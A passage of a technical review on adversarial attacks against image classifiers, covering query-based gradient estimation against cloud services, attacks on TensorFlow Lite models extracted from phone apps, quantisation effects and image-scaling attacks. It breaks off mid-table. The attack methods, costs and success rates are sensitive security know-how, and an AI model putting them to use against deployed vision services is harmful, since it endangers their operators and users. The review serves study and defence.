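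An adversarially trained substitute loses its advantage when its architecture is similar to the target's. Attacks crafted on the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks crafted on the adversarially trained version. The training recipe probably matters too. In Berdibekov's contest test, adversarial examples from four adversarially trained networks fooled Inception v4 only 21.9% of the time, about half the rate for a single ordinary Inception v3. The contest report notes that adversarial training often leads to gradient masking, and a substitute with useless gradients would be a poor source of attacks. Awad and colleagues also attacked with eight times the perturbation budget they had used in training, so their results provide little evidence about small perturbations.

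### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a substitute model. Let $F(x)$ be the score that the service returns for the label the attacker wants, and $g$ its unknown gradient. The obvious way to estimate $g$ is to raise and lower each pixel value in turn by a small amount $σ$ and compare the two scores. An input image for Inception v3 has 268,203 pixel values, so the attacker needs 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries to estimate the gradient for a single step.

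Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the pixel values at once. They draw a direction $u$ whose entries are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and query the picture moved a little way along $u$ and a little way back. For small σ, the two scores give the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{F(x+\sigma u)-F(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\approx\sum_j g_j u_j$$

This single number mixes the slopes of all the pixel values. Multiplying it by $u_i$ separates out the slope of value $i$:

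$$u_i\sum_j g_j u_j=g_i u_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}g_j u_i u_j$$

On average $u_i^2$ is 1 and $u_i u_j$ is 0, so the average of the whole expression is $g_i$. The attacker therefore averages over $n$ random directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_k)-F(x-\sigma u_k)\big]\,u_k$$

In a picture with only two values, whose slopes are 3 and −1, the direction (1, 1) has a slope of 2. Multiplying the direction by its slope gives (2, 2). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of 4, which gives (4, −4). The average of the two results is (3, −1), the true gradient.

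Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient, which has 268,203 components, using 50 queries along 25 random directions. They then ran projected gradient descent with the estimate in place of the true gradient. The estimate is very rough, but its signs agree with those of the true gradient slightly more often than chance, which is enough over many steps. The method is a special case of natural evolution strategies (NES), a technique for optimising functions that have no usable gradient.

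Their σ of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale is about a quarter of a grey level. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away most changes that small, so an attacker who can only upload such files would need larger steps.

### When the service returns less

Many services list scores for only a few labels. If an attacker wants a picture of skiers to be classified as "dog", that label is usually missing from the output, so the attacker has no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues instead start from a picture of a dog. They make it more like the skiing picture in stages by shrinking the permitted distance between the two, and between stages they use estimated gradients to raise the score for "dog". If a step would push "dog" off the list, they try a smaller one.

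If the service returns only a label, the attacker has no score to compare but can estimate a substitute. A label that survives small random changes is more robust than one that doesn't, so the attacker can query many noisy copies of the picture and count how many still get the target label. If 40 out of 50 do, the substitute score is 0.8, which goes into the gradient formula like any other score. The drawback is that each score now takes 50 queries and each gradient 2,500.

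Ilyas and colleagues tested all three situations on a pretrained Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, about 13 grey levels, and random target labels. They used 1,000 images, or 100 when only the label was visible, and counted an attack as successful only if the network returned the target label. They didn't mention TensorFlow. The table adds the cost, based on the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai charged in 2018 after the first 2,500 queries, and the time, assuming one query per second.

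| Visible to the attacker | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 3 hours |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 14 hours |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 31 days |

### Skiers labelled as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. They didn't know how many possible labels it had. The number of labels it returned varied from picture to picture, and their confidence scores didn't add up to 100%.

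The researchers chose a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski", among other things, and picked "dog" as the target. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like the skiers but whose top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. The budget was ε = 0.1, about 26 grey levels, twice as much as in the Inception v3 tests. The service also returned "snow" with 84%, so the attack put a false label at the top without removing all the true ones.

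According to Ilyas and colleagues, this was the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. They showed one picture and gave no success rate or query count, so their result proves only that such an attack was possible in 2018. Providers usually don't disclose which framework a cloud service uses, and the researchers didn't know how this one worked internally. Cloud Vision is therefore not a confirmed TensorFlow case, even though Google owns both.

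### Does hiding the model protect it?

Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder. How much harder depends mostly on the attacker's goal and on what the service returns. In the 2018 tests, hiding all the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. A limit of one query per second would be a minor obstacle for an attacker who sees every score, but an attacker who sees only labels would need a month per picture.

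Attackers need far fewer queries if any wrong label will do. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 had labelled correctly, with ε = 0.05, visible scores and at most 10,000 queries per image. The framework used to run the model is unknown. SimBA, which tries one random change at a time, succeeded on 84.8% of the images, with a median of 1,021 queries per success. Square Attack, which adds coloured squares at random, succeeded on 99.6%. At Clarifai's old price, 10,000 queries would cost $24. That price applied only above 2,500 queries, and SimBA's median is below that threshold.

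Krone and colleagues reduced the number of queries further. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack, and both had a 100% success rate at ε = 8. Their attack trains a very small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and tests most of its changes on that network instead of the target.

Other recent attacks need fewer queries because they combine querying with transfer. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing number of methods that learn from substitute models beforehand and use the target's outputs only to adjust the result. If newer methods need fewer queries than the 2.7 million of 2018, label-only access is also less of an obstacle than it seemed then. Researchers are still working on targeted label-only attacks, the hardest kind, as in *GuidedRay* (2026).

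A service can also try to detect the attack. The queries used to estimate one gradient are nearly identical pictures, and normal customers rarely send dozens of those, so several detectors compare each query with earlier ones. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes an add-on defence against attacks that use scores. An attacker might try to avoid detection by spreading the queries over many accounts. The queries that train a substitute are harder to recognise, because they start from many different pictures and the attacker sends them before making any adversarial example.

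Query limits and detectors of this kind don't stop an attacker who downloads a public network, computes the adversarial example on it and uploads the result once. That attacker can't check in advance whether the example will work and has little chance of producing a chosen label. But one upload may well be enough for an untargeted attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. At ε = 16, GRA had a success rate of 82% against Inception v3, and Huang's ensemble had a success rate of 92% against Inception v4.

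## Can the TensorFlow Lite models inside phone apps be fooled?

An app that labels pictures can send each photograph to a server or run the classifier on the phone. Running it on the phone is faster, works without a connection and keeps the photograph private, but it also gives everyone who installs the app a copy of the model. An Android app is an archive that ordinary tools can open, and a .tflite file inside it contains the network's structure and all its weights.

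Developers can encrypt the model file, but many don't. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) cites an earlier survey in which the owners of only 47 of 120 popular deep-learning apps took any measures to protect their models. An attacker with an unprotected file knows far more than one who can only query a web service. The attack is still hindered because the file doesn't fully describe what its inputs and outputs mean, and because TensorFlow Lite can't compute gradients.

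### Public parents

Huang and colleagues collected 62,822 apps from image-related categories of Google Play. They found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. Of these, 182 were identical copies from one Google framework, which left 85 to study. The researchers compared each of the 85 with the pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, treating a network as a sequence of layers:

$$\text{structural similarity}=\frac{2L_{\text{match}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

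Here $L_{\text{match}}$ is the length of the longest sequence of layers that both networks contain in the same order, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of layers in the two networks. If an app's model has 70 layers, a public model has 66 and 65 of them match, the similarity is 130/136, or 96%. For pairs that scored at least 80%, the researchers also compared the weights. They divided the length of the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights by the total number of layers compared.

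Of the 85 models, 43 were more than 80% similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub. Twenty-one were based on MobileNet V1 or V2, and two on Inception v3. Six of the 43 shared more than 95% of their weights with the original model, so their developers had probably trained only a new last layer.

An app model built by retraining part of a public model shares that model's weaknesses, because the layers left unchanged compute the same internal values in both networks. If a small change to a picture of a rose makes those values resemble the ones for a different object, the app's last layer receives the same misleading values, whatever labels it was trained to give. An attacker can therefore craft the change on the public model without computing a gradient in the app's model. As the developer retrains more layers, the internal values of the two models differ more, until the attack works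 no better than ordinary transfer between two networks.

### Attacks computed on the parent

To test this, Huang and colleagues picked ten app models descended from MobileNet V1 or V2 and found ten pictures for each on the internet. They used eleven methods to compute adversarial examples on each model's parent, which makes this a grey-box attack, and gave them to the app's model. An attempt succeeded if the model mislabelled the picture and two researchers couldn't see the alteration. For comparison, the team used the same methods to compute examples on a randomly chosen pretrained model. The table shows average success rates over the eleven methods.

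| What the app's model recognises | Similarity to parent | Attack through the parent | Attack through a random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers | 98% | 57% | 31% |
| Pokémon characters | 97% | 45% | 20% |
| Scenes | 81% | 28% | 2% |
| Plants | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| ImageNet objects | 48% | 26% | 0% |
| Products | 47% | 12% | 0% |
| Flowers | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Actors | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Traffic conditions | 45% | 7% | 0% |
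| Spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% |

The study's abstract states that the approach successfully attacked all ten apps, meaning that each model mislabelled at least one picture under at least one method. Nine of the eleven methods never fooled the fruit model. Averaged over all models and methods, attacks through the parent model succeeded 23% of the time, while those through a random model succeeded 7% of the time.

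Similarity to the parent and success rate had a correlation of 0.93, but this may overstate how much weakness the models inherited. Attacks through a random model fooled the Pokémon classifier on exactly two pictures out of ten with all eleven methods, and the skin-cancer classifier on three out of ten with all but one. That would happen if the two models had misclassified those pictures before any attack, but this is a guess because the study gives no accuracy for the unaltered pictures. Subtracting the random-model rate from each result lowers the correlation to about 0.76, which still shows a relationship, though it is based on ten models and a hundred pictures.

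Yujin Huang and Chunyang Chen extended the method in 2022 as Smart App Attack. It identifies the pretrained model and the kind of fine-tuning an app's developer used, then uses them to build a close substitute for the app's model. The review *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded against 38 (72%) of 53 Android apps that used transfer learning (reusing a pretrained model for a new task). Yujin Huang is also the first author of that review, which doesn't state how many pictures an app had to mislabel for the attack to count as successful.

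### What the file leaves out

A model file turns one grid of numbers into another. The app's code, rather than the model file, usually specifies whether pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and that the third output stands for "green light". An attacker who guesses the scaling wrongly gives the network pictures it can't recognise, even before altering them.

Deng, Chen and colleagues built a tool that recovers this information (*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, 2022). It traces how a picture travels through the app's code to the model and what the app does with the result. It then gathers test pictures with suitable labels from public collections and search engines.

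The researchers applied it to 62,583 apps collected from Google Play and other app stores between May 2020 and October 2021. They found 960 models, 245 of them distinct, in 568 apps. Of the distinct models, 128 were TensorFlow Lite and 33 were ordinary TensorFlow. The rest, about a third, used other frameworks such as Caffe and NCNN.

A model counted as fooled if at least one of nine methods made it mislabel at least 80% of the test pictures, with 50 pictures per label. The 80% threshold was demanding, but the test was otherwise lenient because any wrong label counted, the budget was a generous ε = 16, and only one method had to succeed.

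| Access to the model | Models | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, usable by existing attack software as it stood | 21 | 16 |
| Unprotected, but needed details from the app's code | 156 | 80 |
| Protected, extracted while the app was running | 27 | 7 |
| Protected, reachable only by queries through the running app | 33 | 9 |
| Closed framework, reachable only by queries | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 245 | 116 |

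Deng and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 6.53% to 47.35%. The lower figure is 16 out of 245 models, but existing software could be tried on only 21 of them without changing the model first, and it fooled 76% of those. The 6.53% therefore mostly reflects how rarely an extracted file is ready to use, and is a poor measure of how well app models resist attack.

The remaining 129 models aren't necessarily robust, since a model that mislabelled 79% of its altered pictures would be among them. Some may also process sound or text rather than images, because Deng and colleagues write that they attacked only image models but include every distinct model in their total.

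### Does the lack of gradients protect a model?

TensorFlow Lite runs a network forwards, from picture to label, but doesn't support backpropagation, so even an attacker who has every weight can't use the library to compute a gradient. Deng and colleagues considered it impossible to turn a TensorFlow Lite file back into the original TensorFlow model, because rounding the weights to fewer digits can't be undone.

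An attacker doesn't need the developer's original weights, because the model in the app uses the rounded weights, which are all in the file. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could rebuild the same network in PyTorch, which does compute gradients.

The rounding turned out to be one of the easier difficulties. A typical compressed file stores a weight as a whole number $q$ from 0 to 255, together with a zero point $z$ and a scale $s$. The weight that the network uses is

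$$w=(q-z)\,s$$

With $z=128$ and $s=0.01$, a stored value of 150 represents a weight of 0.22. The converter calculates these weights once and writes them into the new model as ordinary fractions. It replaces TensorFlow Lite operations that PyTorch lacks with combinations of simpler ones. For a developer's custom operations, it looks for a standard operation with a similar name and checks on 100 random inputs that the outputs nearly agree.

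Zhou and colleagues tried to convert 244 models from 173,905 Google Play apps published in 2021 and 2022. Existing tools converted 16 of them, and the team's own tool converted 226. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations. In most cases, the converted model's outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth of their range. An ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 70.62% to 70.59% after conversion.

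The researchers then attacked nine TensorFlow Lite classifiers, some from the 2021 app study and some from TensorFlow Hub. They ran projected gradient descent on each model's converted copy and gave the resulting pictures to the original. For comparison, they used a grey-box attack, which started from a similar public model fine-tuned on data for the same task. They counted only pictures that the original had labelled correctly, and any wrong label was a success. The table gives success rates for the smallest and largest changes they allowed.

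| Classifier | Converted copy, size 0.01 | Similar model, size 0.01 | Converted copy, size 1.0 | Similar model, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.0% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava diseases | 58.0% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 1.3% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 0.6% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
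| Skin cancers | 1.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Plant diseases | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in attack success from 10.23% to 89.03% with a change a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from the ImageNet row, where attacks through the converted copy work best at the small size. At that size, four of the nine classifiers mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pictures. When the changes are equal, at size 1.0, using the copy gives a large advantage for every classifier, and a larger one when the attacker wants a particular label. These targeted attacks succeeded on 72% to 99.9% of the pictures through the copy, compared with at most 11% through a similar model.

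The sizes are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues call them L2 distances, but 0.01 would be about a thirtieth of the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to get any wrong label from Inception v3. Zhou and colleagues probably used a different scale. The sizes can still be compared within the table, but not with those in other studies.

Software could overcome the lack of gradients in 226 of the 244 models. That lack may also become less common, because TensorFlow has supported training on the phone since version 2.7, released in November 2021, and a model that can train on a phone has to compute gradients there. Deng and colleagues found no app that used the feature. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues identify on-device training as a new source of exposed gradients that security researchers have yet to explore.

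### Why the percentages differ so much

Set side by side, the four studies appear to disagree about whether app models are easy to fool.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 10 models descended from MobileNet | A mislabelled picture with no visible change | 23% of attempts, at least one on every model |
| Smart App Attack, 2022 | 53 apps that used transfer learning | A successfully attacked app | 72% of apps |
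| Deng and colleagues, 2022 | 245 models of many kinds | At least 80% of pictures mislabelled | 47% of models |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 9 classifiers with public test data | A mislabelled picture that was correct before | 0.6% to 100% of pictures, depending on model and size of change |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In the 2021 results, every model was fooled at least once, and 23% of attempts succeeded. Deng and colleagues count a model as fooled only if one method works on 80% of its pictures. By that rule, only the skin-cancer classifier would count, or 10% of the models.

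The choice of apps also matters. In 2021, Huang and colleagues chose models derived from two popular public networks, and Smart App Attack covered only apps that reused a pretrained model. Both selections favour an attack that relies on a public parent model. Deng and colleagues used whatever models they found, including encrypted and proprietary ones.

Deng and colleagues found that the models that attacks often fooled generally had more than ten labels and a complicated structure. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this, since the most vulnerable classifier at the small size was the one with ImageNet's many labels. A classifier with two or three labels has fewer wrong answers available, and its labels often differ more from each other.

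Testing an extracted model file is also different from testing the running app. The 2021 and 2024 studies gave adversarial examples directly to the extracted models. Deng and colleagues fooled 103 of the 204 models they had extracted (50%) and 13 of the 41 they reached only through the running app (32%). The attacker also had less information about those 41 models, so the app can't account for the whole gap.

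*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, lists two further results. One black-box attack succeeded 66.6% of the time on ten real apps. TIM, a 2024 tool that rebuilds both the model's gradients and the app's handling of pictures, found 47% vulnerable in a study of 1,250 apps. For the same reasons, these figures can't be ranked against the others.

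### From a fooled file to a fooled user

An attacker who has fooled a model extracted from an app still has to get the altered picture into someone else's copy of the app. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong and less practical assumption, because the phone's owner normally decides what to photograph. A skin-cancer app's user, for example, photographs their own skin, and a stranger has no chance to alter the pixels. An attacker could instead tamper with the app and persuade people to install the altered version, but that attack doesn't require an adversarial picture.

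The assumption is more realistic when the attacker supplies the picture. Deng and colleagues found the same TensorFlow model for detecting indecent images in 19 social and video apps. They made the model flag a photograph of a dog by changing its pixel values by up to 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 36 grey levels. Someone who wanted an indecent picture to pass as harmless would need the opposite result, which their example doesn't demonstrate. That person would choose the picture and could send it without touching the recipients' phones.

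In another test, Deng and colleagues sent 50,000 queries to a traffic-light classifier in a dashboard-camera app and trained a MobileNet substitute on the answers. The app's model did not come from TensorFlow. Eight of ten targeted adversarial examples made on the substitute also worked on the app's model. The researchers suggest that an attacker could fool such an app by fixing an adversarial sign to the car in front, but they report no road test.

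### Locking up the model

Encrypting a model keeps many people from extracting it. Deng and colleagues extracted models from 241 of 246 unprotected apps, but from only 13 of the 70 apps that encrypted or obfuscated their models (obfuscation scrambles names and structure so that a file is hard to interpret). But even a stronger cipher can't fully protect a model, because the phone has to decrypt it before using it. An attacker who runs the app on their own phone can look for the decrypted copy in memory.

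Other methods try to protect the model while it runs. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues compare what these methods achieve and what they cost:

- ModelObfuscator disguises a network's structure and weights. It slows the model by only about 1% but uses about 20% more memory, and later work showed that an attacker can recover information by observing the model as it runs.
- DynaMO was a response to that weakness. It reduced the extraction of weights from 98.76% to 52.52%, and increased memory use by 28%.
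- MMGuard ties a model to its app, so that a stolen copy gives useless answers. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the start-up. Because the check runs on the phone, an attacker can try to remove it.
- A trusted execution environment is a part of the phone's hardware that even the operating system can't inspect. Running the model there gives stronger protection, but memory is scarce, and phone makers have no widely adopted common system for it.

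All forms of obfuscation also have a limit, according to the review, because the disguised model must still compute the same labels as the original. The correct calculation therefore has to happen somewhere on the phone, where an attacker may be able to observe it.

Encryption and obfuscation make a model's weights harder to obtain but don't change them, so an adversarial example that fooled the model before its developer encrypted it will still fool it afterwards. An attacker who can query the app, or guess which public model the app's model was built from, may find such an example without opening the file. Secrecy is therefore less useful for a MobileNet with a new last layer than for a model unlike any public one. In 2021, Huang and colleagues advised developers to change both the structure and the weights of a public model as much as possible.

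Research on defences has concentrated on theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of on-device models published between 2019 and 2025, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack studies concerned adversarial examples, but the reviewers found no defence study that addressed them. Half of the defence studies aimed to protect the developer's intellectual property.

The gap is real but not quite complete, because the review's list of attack studies leaves out the work of Deng and colleagues, who tried several general defences on 20 models from real apps. Adversarial training stopped an average of 37.5% of the adversarial examples. Altering each picture before classification, for example by compressing it, stopped 17%. They found no evidence that any app in their collection used a defence of this kind.

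## Does TensorFlow itself make a classifier easier or harder to fool?

A network's weights determine most of what it does, but the library that runs it also has some influence. TensorFlow carries out the arithmetic, can round a model's numbers to make the file smaller, and often shrinks the photograph to the size the network accepts. Each of these steps could strengthen or weaken an adversarial example.

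### The same architectures in two libraries

*Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (Eslami Abyane and Hemmati, 2021) compared TensorFlow Lite with PyTorch Mobile, Facebook's equivalent. The study used TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and 3,000 ImageNet validation images that all versions labelled correctly on a PC.

The researchers computed adversarial examples on the PC with the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Boundary Attack. The first two methods could change each pixel value by at most 0.005, which is about 1.3 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The Boundary Attack is a black-box attack that needs only the winning label. It starts from a picture that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original in thousands of small steps, while trying to keep the label wrong.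 The researchers saved the images as PNG files, which compress without losing detail, and classified them on an Android phone. They counted an attack as successful if the phone returned any wrong label.

Neither TensorFlow Lite nor PyTorch Mobile was more robust overall. MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 were harder to fool with the sign methods in TensorFlow Lite and with the Boundary Attack in PyTorch Mobile. The reverse was true for Inception v3. In TensorFlow Lite, the fast method fooled MobileNetV2 on 77% of the pictures, ResNet-50 on 74% and Inception v3 on 56%.

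These differences probably come from the weights. The TensorFlow networks came from Keras and the PyTorch networks from torchvision, PyTorch's own collection, so the two versions of each architecture had different weights. The same pattern appeared on the PC, where neither phone runtime was involved.

Moving one trained network from PC to phone is a better test of the software, because the weights stay the same. In most cases, the attacks' success rates hardly changed. The largest exception was the Boundary Attack on PyTorch's MobileNetV2, which succeeded 12.5% less often on the phone. That attack leaves its pictures just across the border between two labels, so a tiny numerical difference can restore the correct label. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers to save the pictures as PNG files had already undone many of these attacks.

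Zhou and colleagues' experiments with phone apps also suggest that the library matters little. Pictures computed on PyTorch copies of TensorFlow Lite models nearly always fooled the original models when the researchers allowed larger changes to the pictures.

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati also mention a 2019 comparison by Guo and colleagues, which found that PyTorch and another library, MXNet, were more vulnerable than their competitors on a PC, but they describe its networks as very simple and unrealistic.

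### What rounding to 8 bits does

Developers often quantise a model before putting it on a phone. Full 8-bit quantisation rounds both the weights and the activations, the values the network computes between its layers. Each activation can then take only 256 values.

Suppose a network adds two activations to get its score for "cat" and two others to get its score for "dog", and quantisation rounds each activation to the nearest 0.1. In the following invented example, an attacker alters two pictures, and each alteration changes every activation by 0.02.

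| Picture | "Cat" activations | "Dog" activations | Scores without rounding | Scores with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, clean | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.52 | cat 1.16, dog 1.12 | cat 1.2, dog 1.1 |
| First, altered | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.62, 0.54 | cat 1.12, dog 1.16 | cat 1.2, dog 1.1 |
| Second, clean | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.54, 0.48 | cat 1.12, dog 1.02 | cat 1.2, dog 1.0 |
| Second, altered | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.56, 0.50 | cat 1.08, dog 1.06 | cat 1.0, dog 1.1 |

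In the first picture, the change fools the original network but has no effect on the quantised one, because every activation still rounds to the same number as before. In the second picture, three activations cross a rounding threshold, and only the quantised network's output changes. A developer who tests a model only before converting it would miss this error.

A real network has many thousands of activations, and some will always be close to a threshold, so a crafted change is unlikely to disappear completely. The steps are also finer than in the example, at about 0.024 for an activation that ranges from 0 to 6.

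Eslami Abyane and Hemmati measured the effect by giving their adversarial examples to 8-bit versions of the same networks. The success rate fell in every case, by a median of 3.6% for the fast method, 2.4% for the basic iterative method and 23.8% for the Boundary Attack, whose pictures lie closest to the border.

They recommend quantisation as a defence that takes little compute, but their experiment doesn't test it against an attacker who expects it. They generated every adversarial example on the unquantised network, so the results show how well such examples transfer to the quantised copy. Examples made with the two sign methods transfer almost completely.

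### Attacks that suit 8-bit models badly

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) examines networks on microcontrollers, the very small computers in devices such as doorbells and parking monitors. Many of these devices can run only quantised networks. Earlier research found that quantised networks resist some attacks better than full-precision networks do. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that this finding is misleading because the attacks were designed for networks without rounding.

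The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed from a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Huckelberry and colleagues took the first five rows from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto and produced the last two themselves.

| Attack | Output the attacker needs | 8-bit network | 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, max-norm | Scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
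| Square Attack, L2 | Scores | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | Label | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Fast gradient sign on a substitute | Label | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Projected gradient descent on a substitute | Label | 47.3 | 44.6 |

ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences between scores. In a quantised network, the scores change in steps, so if a small change to the picture doesn't reach the next step, the scores stay the same and the estimated gradient is zero. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the attacker can't get a useful gradient.

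The attacks that use only labels were about as damaging to the 8-bit network as to the 32-bit one, so the 8-bit network still has adversarial examples. However, the Boundary Attack changed pixel values by 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 20 grey levels) for the 8-bit network and 0.01 (about 3 grey levels) for the 32-bit network. Rounding may therefore offer some real protection by forcing the attacker to make a larger change.

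Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the steps that quantisation creates in a network's output by attacking an unquantised substitute, trained much as Papernot and colleagues had trained theirs. They recorded the 8-bit target's labels for 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 or MobileNet on the images with those labels. The substitutes matched the target's labels on about 83% of images. The adversarial examples had a perturbation budget of ε = 8.

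Projected gradient descent reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The attacker needs temporary physical access to the device to send it queries in place of the camera's signal. On three commercial boards, 50,000 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours.

The 8-bit and 32-bit networks seem to share the weaknesses that this attack exploits. The paper claims that these weaknesses are specific to quantised hardware, but its figures don't support that. The same pictures removed 47.3 points from the 8-bit network and 44.6 from the 32-bit one. On a second task, deciding whether a picture contains a person, projected gradient descent removed 10.4 points from the 8-bit network and 12.1 from the 32-bit one.

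The comparison with the score-based attacks is also uneven because the substitute attack could change pixels by up to 8 grey levels, whereas the max-norm Square Attack changed them by about 3. The results do support the narrower point that an attack's failure is poor evidence of robustness if rounding disabled the attack. The substitutes started from Keras weights, but the framework that ran the target networks is unknown, so the experiment is not a confirmed TensorFlow case.

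### A second picture hidden in the first

The clearest weakness in TensorFlow's own code is in how it shrinks pictures before they reach the network. Inception v3 accepts only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to shrink most photographs first. Some shrinking methods read only a few of the original pixels. Xiao and colleagues described in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) how an attacker can use this to make a picture look like one thing at full size and another after shrinking. They published a fuller account in 2019.

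Consider a single row of nine pixels that the software shrinks to three. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, gives a formula for where each new pixel $i$ falls in the original row:

$$x=\left(i-\tfrac12\right)\frac{N}{I}$$

Here $N$ is the old number of pixels and $I$ the new one. With $N=9$ and $I=3$, the positions are 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5, which are the centres of the second, fifth and eighth pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies those three pixels and ignores the other six. An attacker who wants the network to receive the values 50, 120 and 30 only has to write them in those places:

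| Row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Altered | 200, **50**, 200, 200, **120**, 200, 200, **30**, 200 |
| Altered, after nearest-neighbour scaling | 50, 120, 30 |
| Altered, after averaging each group of three | 150, 173, 143 |

Nearest-neighbour scaling leaves nothing of the original row. Averaging keeps most of the row's brightness, although the attacker's values still leave a trace. The attack is harder to see in two dimensions because the software reads only one pixel in nine.

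TensorFlow's usual method is bilinear scaling, which blends the closest pixels in each direction. In this example it would give the same result as nearest-neighbour scaling, because each sampling position falls exactly on the centre of a pixel. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this happens whenever the shrinking factor is an odd whole number.

### Which resizing modes are exposed

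Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why the attack is possible. A scaling method computes each new pixel from a window of old ones. The window's width is $\sigma$, and the software moves it along by the shrinking factor $\beta$. If the factor is larger than the width, the software skips the pixels in between. The share $r$ of pixels that it reads is at most

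$$r\le\frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where $h$ and $v$ stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The researchers looked up the window widths in the source code of TensorFlow 1.14. The last column below applies the formula to a photograph that is ten times too large in each direction.

| TensorFlow mode | Window width | Share of pixels read |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1% |
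| Bilinear | 2 | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16% |
| Area | Same as the shrinking factor | 100% |

The attacker can lower the share by starting with a larger photograph. Area scaling averages every pixel in the window, however large the photograph is.

To hide a target picture $T$ in a source picture $S$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the shrunken result match the target within a small tolerance $\kappa$:

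$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\operatorname{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\kappa$$

This formula doesn't include the network, so the attacker doesn't need to know its weights. The attacker does need to know the scaling method and the input size, but can find both by sending a few test pictures. Even a network that resisted every ordinary adversarial example would be vulnerable, because it would correctly label the scaled picture it received.

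Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on VGG19, another standard network, with 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures. They counted an attack as successful if the network's top five labels for the shrunken picture included at least one of its top five for the target. The attack succeeded against TensorFlow's nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic modes. They also asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size pictures. When the shrinking factor was above 5, the participants usually did not notice the hidden picture.

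### Inception v3 with TensorFlow's default settings

Lohn tested TensorFlow's default resizing function with Inception v3, so this is a confirmed TensorFlow case. He used 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, each once as the large picture (2,000 by 2,000 pixels) and once as the hidden one (299 by 299). He skipped the optimisation and copied each hidden pixel into the four places that bilinear scaling would read, which overwrites at most 9% of the large picture.

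The table shows how often Inception v3's top label was right for the large picture and for the hidden one. The anti-aliasing option widens the window when the function shrinks a picture.

| Input | Label of the large picture | Label of the hidden picture |
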